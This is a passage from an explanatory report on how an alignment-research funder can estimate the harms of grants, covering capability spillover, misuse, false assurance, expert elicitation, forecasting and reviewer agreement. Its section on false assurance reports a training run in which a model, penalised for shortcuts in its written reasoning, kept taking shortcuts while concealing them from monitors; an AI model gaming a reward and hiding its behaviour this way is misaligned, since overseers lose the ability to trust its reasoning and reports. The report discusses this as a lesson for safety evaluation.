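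These figures come from models released by mid-2024, and correlations can change. ANLI, a language test whose questions the best models of its time had answered wrongly, may once have measured something other than capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. A funder in late 2026 should recalculate the figures with current models before relying on them.

### A funding gate built on the correlation

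Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes turning this correlation into a rule. In Kapelko's scheme, an independent body arranges deals between AI companies, charges a fee for the extra danger each deal creates, and spends the money on alignment research. It funds only projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. That limit has to be lower than a critical value:

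> critical correlation = (T × G × a) / (T × G × a + L × k)

T is the time companies spend on safety research before release. G is how much more valuable AI has to become, on a logarithmic scale, before they would race to release it. The letter a stands for how much safety a unit of money buys, L for how much safety there is still to learn, and k for how much a unit of leaked money speeds up capabilities. If T × G × a is 3 and L × k is 1, the critical correlation is 75%. If AI then advances until G is a third of what it was, the critical correlation falls to 50%, so the funder has to get stricter as AI approaches the point where companies would race.

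A big enough budget lets safety research win the race against capabilities, but only below the critical value. In a stricter version of the model, a very large budget makes things worse if there is any leakage. This is a useful warning to a funder that expects to grow quickly, but it depends on the false assumption that the correlation is the share of the money that leaks into capabilities.

Ren and colleagues compared different models, so they didn't measure how improving one model's safety affects its capabilities. A project could raise ETHICS scores without making the model more capable, and the gate would still reject it because of the benchmark's 82.2% correlation with capabilities. The gate would also pass a project that reduced sycophancy with a training method that makes models better at everything. Kapelko's formulas also assume a correlation between 0 and 100%, so for a project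 with sycophancy's −66.8%, they imply that about 167% of the money goes into safety.

Applicants would also soon learn to choose their benchmarks. The same calibration project would fail the gate with the Brier score and pass with the other measure. A strict gate would also turn down work that has no benchmark, such as theoretical work and the archive of failed experiments, which is the safer of the two invented grants.

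Kapelko admits that interpretability research has no agreed standard and that no available method can remove all the leakage. The defence is that nobody measures leakage today, so even a rough filter should improve on current funding. That is true only if the filter's mistakes do less harm than the leakage it prevents. A filter that favours any proposal with a number that makes it look good could easily do worse than a careful reader. The correlation is better used as a reason to ask an applicant more questions.

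Measuring the project's own effect directly is more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general performance. A funder can ask for both figures from a pilot that compares the same starting model with and without the method. Suppose the safety score rises by ten points in two pilots, but general performance rises by eight points in the first and not at all in the second. The first project may simply be capability research.

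### A checklist for spillover

Some proposals arrive before any pilot. For these, reviewers can adapt the checklist in the same paper, which has 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own work. Six of them deal with the balance between safety and capabilities. In plainer words:

- Why would this improve safety more than it improves capabilities?
- What is one way it could speed up capabilities or bring the dangers closer?
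- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general aims such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or carrying out clear instructions?
- Are cleverer or better-educated people known to be better at the skill in question?
- Does the safety come from making the system more capable?

The training method gets a plain "yes" to the fourth question, since its whole purpose is to make models follow instructions. The archive would probably get a "no" to the last four. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't treat any single answer as decisive. Other questions on the list are about whether the benefit is real, such as whether the method would reduce performance so much that companies wouldn't adopt it.

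Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the checklist for adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool, but it also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train, so the work looks very safe. Under the second question, they noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they left the spillover boxes unticked, partly because that was separate work. A funder shouldn't copy them here, because most spillover is separate work by other people. The reviewer has to think about what others will do with the method.

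### How much spillover to accept

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that cautious safety researchers avoid improving general capabilities at all. Some alignment researchers think this rule would exclude much of the most useful work. A model that breaks easily or confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell, so anyone who fixes those problems makes AI more valuable. Suppose one project produces one unit of safety progress and no capability progress, and another produces ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress. A funder following the rule would choose the first project. That is the right choice only if the harm from one unit of capability progress outweighs the good from nine units of safety progress.

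Defenders of the strict rule accept that the balance of good and bad effects is what ultimately matters. But they don't trust researchers to judge it, because researchers want their own projects to go ahead and their field offers huge rewards for making models stronger. Defenders also distinguish commercial value from general capability, since making a model resist attacks makes it easier to sell but no smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers can leave advancing capabilities to the rest of the field and study the results later.

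The point about trust is persuasive for researchers, but a funder can ask someone with no stake in the second project to estimate its benefits and spillover. If that person thinks the benefits are much larger, the funder should fund it. The strict rule is a sensible fallback when no such estimate is available. The distinction between value and capability is less useful to a funder, because profits from a more marketable model can pay for the next, stronger one.

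### Misuse by whoever controls the model

A system that reliably does what people want will also do it for bad people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes this as a trade-off. An AI far more capable than any human may take control from humanity if it has the wrong goals, but if it faithfully serves whoever runs it, that person may use it to take control instead. Such misuse requires fairly good alignment, because the person needs the system to follow orders. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although in principle alignment research doesn't have to.

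Misuse on a smaller scale has already begun, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, who describe how governments and AI companies use alignment techniques for censorship and manipulation. Their comparison of the techniques helps to fill in the column for who would have to act:

| Technique | What a censor needs | Depth of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Control of the original training, very large computing resources and a lot of expertise | Fundamental, because the model never learns the facts |
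| Further training on preferences or written rules | The model's parameters, with moderate to high computing resources and expertise | Lasting, though others may train it away or get round it |
| Hidden instructions and filters on answers | Access to the running system and fairly little expertise | Superficial, but easy to change at any time |

A better alignment method might let a propagandist control a model without the embarrassing side effects of cruder methods. China's internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted towards Musk's own political views, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions, and some of these changes also led it to praise Hitler.

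Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness research, which makes models harder to manipulate, as one protection against misuse. Ball and Hackemann describe an opposing view, in which jailbreaks give people living under censorship a way to reach information. Both views can be right because they concern misuse by different parties. Robustness stops outsiders from misusing a model but strengthens the operator's control over it. The effects table should therefore have separate rows for misuse by outsiders and misuse by the operator whenever both matter.

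Before funding, a reviewer can check which of these actors would gain and whether they already have something nearly as good. A colleague could spend a few days trying to misuse an early version. The training method would probably add little to censorship, because censors can already make models refuse questions and governments can ban foreign models. The European rule requires that each row be able to change the balance, so reviewers could leave misuse out of this table as long as they write down why. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, since badly aligned systems also hurt people.

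### False assurance

Evidence of false assurance is hard to get because a misleading result looks like good news. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear case that Google found during a training run. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a big improvement, at least part of which was concealment. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

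Google could discover this only because it could spot shortcuts without relying on the model's own account. A reviewer can likewise ask applicants for a second measure that their training doesn't affect. If the project is a safety test, another team can hide known faults in some models and mix those models with sound ones. A test that misses three out of ten faulty models is not ready to support a decision about release, and even one that catches all ten might miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

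Benchmarks whose scores correlate with capability also give false assurance. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting one part of a bias test as a measure of safety. The text in that part makes the right answer clear, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's creators had included it as an ordinary question-answering task for comparison.

Even accurate assurance can do harm. Suppose a company will release a model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Without a new safety method the chance is 8%, so the company waits. With the method it is 4%, so the company releases the model, and the world faces a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided for now. But if the company would soon have released the model anyway, the method has halved the risk. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the developer would do without the project,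 and may be able to ask.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answered worries about false assurance by saying that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, though they wanted the field to watch for the problem in future. That answer was better in 2022 than it is now, when a company like Google publishes an account of its safety work for a new model.

### Talent and legitimacy

A grant can also draw talent or legitimacy to risky developers. To assess the effect on legitimacy, reviewers can find out whether a developer is a partner in the project and plans to mention it in publicity. To assess the effect on talent, reviewers of a training programme that has run before can look up where its former participants work and what they do there. They should do the same for applicants whom the programme narrowly rejected. If 30 out of 100 participants now build more powerful models for large companies,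 and 25 out of 100 rejected applicants do too, the programme probably accounts for only about five of the 30, so it is less harmful than the participant figure alone would suggest.

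## Getting harm probabilities from experts

An effects table shows how a grant might do harm, but each row still needs a probability. Alignment grants have no accident records, so a funder has to ask experts. Expert elicitation means asking them by a fixed procedure. Engineers began doing this in large studies in 1975, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), and researchers have since checked the results against hundreds of questions whose answers they knew.

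### From a worry to a chain of events

"Could this backfire?" is too vague to have a probability. If two reviewers both answer 10%, one may mean that a company will use the method at all, and the other that powerful AI will arrive a year sooner. A usable question names an event that either happens or doesn't, a date, and a person who will decide whether it happened. For the spillover row of the invented training method, with a grant that starts in January 2027, the reviewers might write:

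| Event | Probability, if the events above it happen |
| --- | --- |
| Publication: by the end of 2027, the team publishes a method that makes models follow complicated instructions better than any public method does. | 70% |
| Adoption: by the end of 2028, at least one of the five largest AI developers sells a model that it trained with the method or a close variant. | 60% |
| Improvement: by mid-2029, a comparison on the same starting model shows that the method lets it finish at least 10% more long jobs. | 60% |

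Multiplying the three probabilities gives 25%, the original estimate for spillover. Splitting the estimate this way is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. A reviewer who puts spillover at 8% may accept the figures for publication and improvement but think adoption is only 20% likely. The fund can then ask someone who has worked at a large developer how such companies choose their training methods, which is much easier to discuss than whether the project is dangerous.

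Each probability has to assume that the earlier events have happened. A reviewer who forgets this will put adoption at 42% and improvement at 25%, because those are the chances as seen from today, and the product will be 7% instead of 25%. The chain leaves out the chance that somebody else would have found the method anyway, because the reviewers already allowed for that when they cut the size of the harm from 90 units to 30. Adding a row for it would count it twice.

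Long chains of steps tend to produce low probabilities. Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%, even though each step sounds nearly certain. Fouchier used a string of reductions like this to reach his estimate of once in 33 billion years for his bird flu laboratory. A chain also describes only one path to the harm. For example, a start-up might adopt the method before any large developer does, and the reviewers have to add that chance separately.

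### Four procedures for a panel

Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare the main procedures for a society of health economists. Four of them could work for a funder:

| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield framework | Cooke's classical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimates | Each expert alone | Each expert alone | Each expert alone, with a facilitator | Each expert alone, with test questions |
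| Contact between experts | A summary of the group's answers, but no discussion | Discussion of the anonymous answers | Full discussion, led by the facilitator | None needed |
| Later estimates | Each expert alone, for one or more further rounds | Each expert alone, once more | The group agrees on one answer | None |
| Final figure | An average, or whatever the group converges on | An average, sometimes weighted | The agreed answer | An average weighted by test results |

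Delphi is the oldest of these and the least strictly defined. Its users have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as a consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version runs a fixed number of rounds and then averages the experts' answers, so it needs no consensus threshold. Because the experts never talk to each other, a senior person can't dominate the others, but nobody can clear up a misunderstanding either.

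In the Sheffield framework, the experts first practise on a toy problem and tell each other about their evidence and vested interests. Each then gives a lowest and highest plausible value, and then a middle one. This order is meant to counter anchoring, in which people stay too close to an initial number. After discussing their values, the experts have to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, but they aren't asked to give up their own opinions.

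Cooke's model weights experts by how well they answer a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Experts answer each question with a range. An expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for accuracy and one for narrow ranges, and it falls to zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The accuracy score measures how easily luck could explain the expert's misses. If an expert gives ten ranges that should each contain the truth 90% of the time, and seven of them miss, the chance of doing that badly by luck is about 1 in 110,000. The narrowness score stops experts from doing well by giving very wide ranges.

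IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", although the experts estimate both before and after the discussion. It suits groups without much money. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) points out that conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator, and a small alignment fund has the same constraint.

IDEA seems the best starting point for such a fund. Soares and colleagues warn against consensus methods for decisions about commissioning more research, because agreement can hide how much the experts differ. IDEA keeps each reviewer's figure separate but still lets a reviewer who has noticed something alarming tell the others. It also avoids a problem at some funds, where one manager scores an application first and the others can see that score and may anchor on it. But Soares and colleagues say that nobody has tested these procedures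 on grant panels, so this recommendation rests on evidence from other fields.

### How well the procedures work

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared three methods on the same people. Three specialists were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. They answered ten seed questions alone, and then again as a group under a slightly modified Sheffield procedure. For Cooke's model, the researchers worked out the weights for each question from the other nine. Lower is better in both columns:

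| | Squared error of the best guess | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst single expert | 2,939.8 | 48.5 |
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| Cooke's model | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| Sheffield framework | 18.8 | 34.9 |

The logarithmic score also accounts for how sure the experts were. Combining the experts helped on almost every measure, although the best expert's guesses had a slightly smaller squared error than the equal-weight average. But the fund wouldn't know in advance who the best expert was, and picking the worst would have given much worse results. The three methods differ only slightly, and three people's answers to ten questions are too little data to show which is better.

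There is much more data on Cooke's model. Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to calculate them, weighting beat a plain average in 32 studies, but that is an easy test. They then calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

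Cooke invented the model, but the paper also reports a weakness in it. On new questions, the weighted panels' accuracy score was only about 75% of the plain averages' score. The weighted panels still won overall because their ranges were about twice as informative, and the test multiplies accuracy by informativeness. A funder who fears overconfidence more than vagueness might reasonably prefer the plain average.

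Earlier checks by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the work to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. They deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour heads, the first expert gets four times the weight of the other, and the panel gives only a 32% chance to the tail it has to predict. This is a real flaw in Clemen's test. In a larger analysis of 62 studies, which tried almost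 every way of dividing the questions, the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. (All 75 million reuse the same 62 studies, so the evidence is much thinner than it sounds.)

The harder objection to weighting experts by their calibration is that they answer too few questions. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most studies ask about ten questions. Weights based on so few answers must be partly noise, even if they help on average.

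Soares and colleagues note that weighting may also give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased. In the motor neurone study, two of the three experts had helped write the grant application for the trial. An applicant's close colleague might know a great deal about how AI companies train models, answer every seed question well, and still be far too optimistic about the applicant's proposal. Seed questions don't detect that bias, so funders still need people with no stake in the grant to estimate the probabilities.

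A fund should start with equal weights and use seed questions to spot reviewers whose answers are wildly off. Even with equal weights, how the fund combines answers can matter. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining the experts' full ranges equally and taking the median improved predictions by 29% over averaging their single best guesses. Performance weights raised the improvement to 58%. These results apply to quantities, such as how many months sooner a capability arrives. There is less evidence for yes-or-no events, but Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) reported in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA did well on geopolitical events against both a plain average and a prediction market.

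### Harms too rare to check

The harms that worry a funder most may have a chance of 1% or less, and most of these studies provide little evidence about such unlikely events. People often judge a probability by how easily they can think of an example. Alignment reviewers all know the story of ChatGPT, so they may overestimate capability spillover from a new training method. False assurance has no equally famous example, so they may underestimate it.

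Experience corrects these mistakes very slowly. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 20 grants a 1% chance of serious harm, and none causes any. That result has an 82% chance if the reviewer is right, but a 36% chance if the true figure is 5%. The fund would need about 60 harmless grants in a row before it could reasonably rule out 5%.

The form can make reviewers' estimates less accurate. If it offers tick boxes of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, a reviewer who thinks the chance of harm is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 9% tick the same box, although their estimates differ by a factor of 90. If the boxes run from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, an unsure reviewer who picks one near the middle will answer about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. An open field that accepts decimals is better than either set of boxes. A fund that already uses boxes could give half its reviewers the open field instead and see how far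 the answers differ.

### What happened when forecasters argued about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument brings people closer to agreement on questions like these. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in various dangers. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

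In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A funder whose reviewers disagree this much about the background danger shouldn't expect another meeting to resolve the disagreement. The reviewers may still agree quite closely on whether a large company will adopt a training method by 2028.

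Some of the tournament's shorter questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
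| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better here, but that doesn't show they are also right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk, so a funder couldn't have used even a large record of past forecasts to decide whom to believe about 2100.

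Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A fund will therefore probably gain more from asking more people than from searching for the single best forecaster. The fund should also have somebody work out what the current trend implies before the reviewers start, especially for the adoption and improvement steps. Reviewers who underestimate AI progress will probably underestimate spillover too.

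### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now add cheap forecasts to a panel, and their forecasting has improved quickly. Lu's (2025) *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the site's human crowd but did clearly worse than a group of experts. Around the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that the models would catch up in late 2026.

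They did so slightly early. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's standing test, draws its questions from data series and prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, and that AI systems might be copying the market prices they could see. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the complaint about copying has some support. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test clearly beat the market price, although that group includes the superforecasters.

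Metaculus's own tournaments address most of these objections. They compared ten professional forecasters, who could see and discuss each other's forecasts, with a team of the ten best bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the bots did. The lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it then fell to 0.26. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Within a year, de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*) went from doubting AI forecasting to believing in it, although he has also been working with an AI forecasting company.

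A funder's questions are harder than most tournament questions because they are conditional, beginning with "if we make this grant". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

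Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show how much a grant changes the chance of adoption. A fund that asks how likely adoption is if it makes the grant might get a high probability simply because it backs strong teams, whose work companies would use anyway. It can instead ask for two forecasts about the same team, one with the grant and one without, and specify everything else that should stay the same. An AI system can do this for hundreds of variations at little cost. Alexander says nobody has yet studied how well this works, though the institute is trying it on a strategy computer game, where researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

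AI forecasters also predict AI progress poorly. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. A fund should therefore treat an AI forecaster as one more reviewer with a known tendency to underestimate AI. It also shouldn't count 50 runs of the same model as 50 opinions. In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

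### Combining five estimates

Suppose five reviewers work through the chain for the training method and put the chance of spillover at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 53%. The mean is 20% and the median is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These reviewers' odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.128. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.142, which is a probability of about 12%.

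| Rule | Chance of spillover | Score of the training method | Score if harm counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 20% | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Median | 10% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

If a unit of harm counts the same as a unit of benefit, the fund should make the grant under all three rules. If harm counts double, the decision depends on the rule, and a fund that hasn't chosen its rule in advance can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

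The mean is right if the fund believes that one of the five reviewers has the correct probability but has no idea which. The expected harm calculated from the mean also equals the average of the five expected harms, as it did for the range of starting probabilities. But the highest estimates dominate the mean. The reviewers at 30% and 53% account for more than four fifths of it, and if a colleague carefully worked out that the chance was 0.02%, not 2%, the mean would fall only from 20% to 19.6%.

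The geometric mean of odds responds strongly to that colleague's answer, falling from 12% to 5%. This is an advantage if people who give extreme answers usually know something. It also gives the same result whether the fund updates the five estimates before or after pooling them. If a pilot study triples everybody's odds of spillover, the pooled figure becomes 30% in either case, while the mean gives 36% or 43% depending on the order. However, one overconfident person can have far too much influence. A reviewer who answers 0% brings the pooled figure to zero, whatever the others think. Williams and colleagues rejected a similar rule for their medical study partly for this reason.

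(It matters that the rule uses odds. Colson and Cooke give the example of experts who say 1% and 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is about 10%. But the chance that the event *doesn't* happen also comes out at 10%, which makes no sense. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.)

The median is the hardest to manipulate, because an enthusiast who writes 0.001% has no more effect on it than one who writes 9%. With an odd number of reviewers, it also handles the pilot study consistently. Metaculus uses it to combine forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and it worked well in the persuasion tournament. But it doesn't reflect how alarmed the minority is. If the two most worried reviewers had both said 90% instead of 30% and 53%, the median would still be 10%.

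For estimates of serious harm, the mean is the best default. The median's good record comes mostly from ordinary questions, where missing a rare disaster matters little. Some evidence also suggests that rules favouring the estimates experts agree on produce overconfident results. Colson and Cooke report that when analysts averaged experts' percentiles, which concentrates the result even more than geometric averaging does, the combined ranges failed a standard accuracy test in 18 of 33 studies. That result is about quantities, not yes-or-no events, so it is only weak evidence here.

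Whichever rule it uses, the fund should keep the five separate figures and find out why one reviewer said 53%. That reviewer may have seen the method working inside a company or misread the question.

### Questions that resolve within two years

Nobody will know for many years, if ever, whether the training method made AI more dangerous. But the fund can ask its reviewers which nearer events would change their minds. In the follow-up to the persuasion tournament, the 22 participants looked for the questions expected to shift their beliefs most by 2030. The fund can do the same over two years, and one obvious question is whether the adoption step of the chain has happened.

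A reviewer who accepts the chain gives adoption a 42% chance by the end of 2028. If it happens, the chance of spillover rises from 25% to 60%, and if it doesn't, this path to spillover is closed. Averaged over the two possibilities, the answer moves the estimate by 29 percentage points. Other questions tell the fund less:

| Proxy question for the end of 2028 | Chance of "yes" | Spillover if "yes" | Spillover if "no" | Average change |
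| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leading developer uses the method | 42% | 60% | 0% | 29 points |
| A leading developer uses the method and says so publicly | 21% | 60% | 16% | 15 points |
| At least 100 other papers cite the method | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5 points |

The fund may only be able to ask whether companies will publicly report using the method, because they needn't reveal how they train their models. If half of the companies that adopt the method keep quiet, the fund will learn of only half the adoptions. Counting citations is easy but hardly useful. The fund should also ask whether an unconnected team will publish an equivalent method by the end of 2028, since this would help to show whether the method would have appeared without the grant.

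To grade the answers, the fund needs a proper scoring rule, which gives reviewers their best expected score when they report what they believe. The plain distance between forecast and outcome isn't a proper rule. Under it, a reviewer who believes there is a 10% chance of adoption has an expected penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting zero. For rare harms, such a rule would reward reviewers for reporting no danger at all.

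The Brier score, which squares the distance, is proper. The logarithmic score is proper too. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both:

| Reviewer's forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic score if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
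| 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 2% | 0.000 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 53% | 0.281 | 0.221 | 0.755 | 0.6 |

If one reviewer gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 2%, and it happens, their Brier scores will be almost the same, even though the first reviewer thought the event twenty times less likely. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, so it is better for small probabilities. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts 0% for an event that happens, so the fund should refuse forecasts below some floor, such as 0.1%.

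*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with a more extreme version of this problem, estimating the chance that a language model produces one particular harmful output, which may be below one in a million. The paper's scores stay finite when the estimate is exactly zero, and they can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Funders worried about missing a danger might want that heavier penalty too, but for a few dozen yes-or-no questions, a logarithmic score with a floor is simpler and probably good enough.

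It takes a long time to distinguish reviewers by their scores. Suppose the true chance of each event is 20%, and one reviewer always says 20% while another always says 10%. They would need to answer about 210 independent questions before the gap between their average logarithmic scores was likely to stand out from luck (two standard errors). A fund that asks five questions about each of 20 grants a year would need about two years of grants, or more if the outcomes are correlated. Until then, the fund can use the scores to identify a reviewer who says 1% about things that keep happening, but not to rank the rest.

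A fund that asks only about the grants it makes will also get a lopsided record of its reviewers' accuracy. If a reviewer's 53% estimate of spillover persuades the fund to reject a proposal, nobody learns whether the estimate was sound. Some questions should therefore resolve even if the fund rejects the proposal, such as whether any leading developer will announce a training method of this kind by the end of 2028.

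## How far reviewers agree, and how many are needed

The five invented reviewers of the training method put its chance of spillover at between 2% and 53%. Five other people might have given the fund a quite different figure and led it to a different decision. Finding out how likely that is requires separate groups to judge the same proposals, as researchers have done with medical grants and AI conference papers. Those reviewers were nearly always judging merit, so the results apply only partly to judgments of harm.

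Inter-rater reliability measures how far scores depend on the proposal rather than on who happened to review it. For a single reviewer it is

> reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers of the same proposal)

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. At 1, everybody gives the same proposal the same score. At 0, one reviewer's score says nothing about what the next will give. If the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance between reviewers is 3, reliability is 0.25, which is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores.

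### The same grants, different reviewers

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. They found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques, partly because reviewers turned comments into numbers differently. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one of the researchers says that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A fund that asks for the probability of a named event avoids some of this, because 10% means the same thing to everyone.

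A larger experiment found a little agreement. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used reviews by 412 scientists, who each read three of 48 NIH proposals, giving about 26 reviewers per proposal. For overall impact, the score that counts most towards funding, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2.

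These figures probably understate how reliable reviewers are. NIH had eventually funded every proposal in both experiments, some after a revision, so neither experiment included hopeless ones. In the example above, if only the better half of the proposals remained, the variance between them would fall from 1 to about 0.36 and reliability from 0.25 to 0.11, even if the reviewers were just as careful. But a fund doesn't need a panel to reject hopeless applications, so the lower figure may be the better guide to its hard decisions.

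*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed far more data, nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Dam had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers differed by the fewest points. Its applications all got similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order.

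In Norway, correcting for harsh and generous reviewers would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of it came from particular reviewers reacting differently to particular applications. Subject specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, possibly because they saw more points to dispute.

Training might do more. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short video about the rating scale on 75 professors, and those who watched it agreed with each other more. But Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

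### What each extra reviewer adds

Averaging several reviewers leaves the differences between proposals intact and shrinks the scatter between reviewers. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result for k reviewers, where r is the reliability of one:

> reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.25, three reviewers reach 0.5. The studies above give:

| | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
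| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical grants, overall impact | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

(The first figure in the top row comes from applying the formula backwards to the result for three reviewers.)

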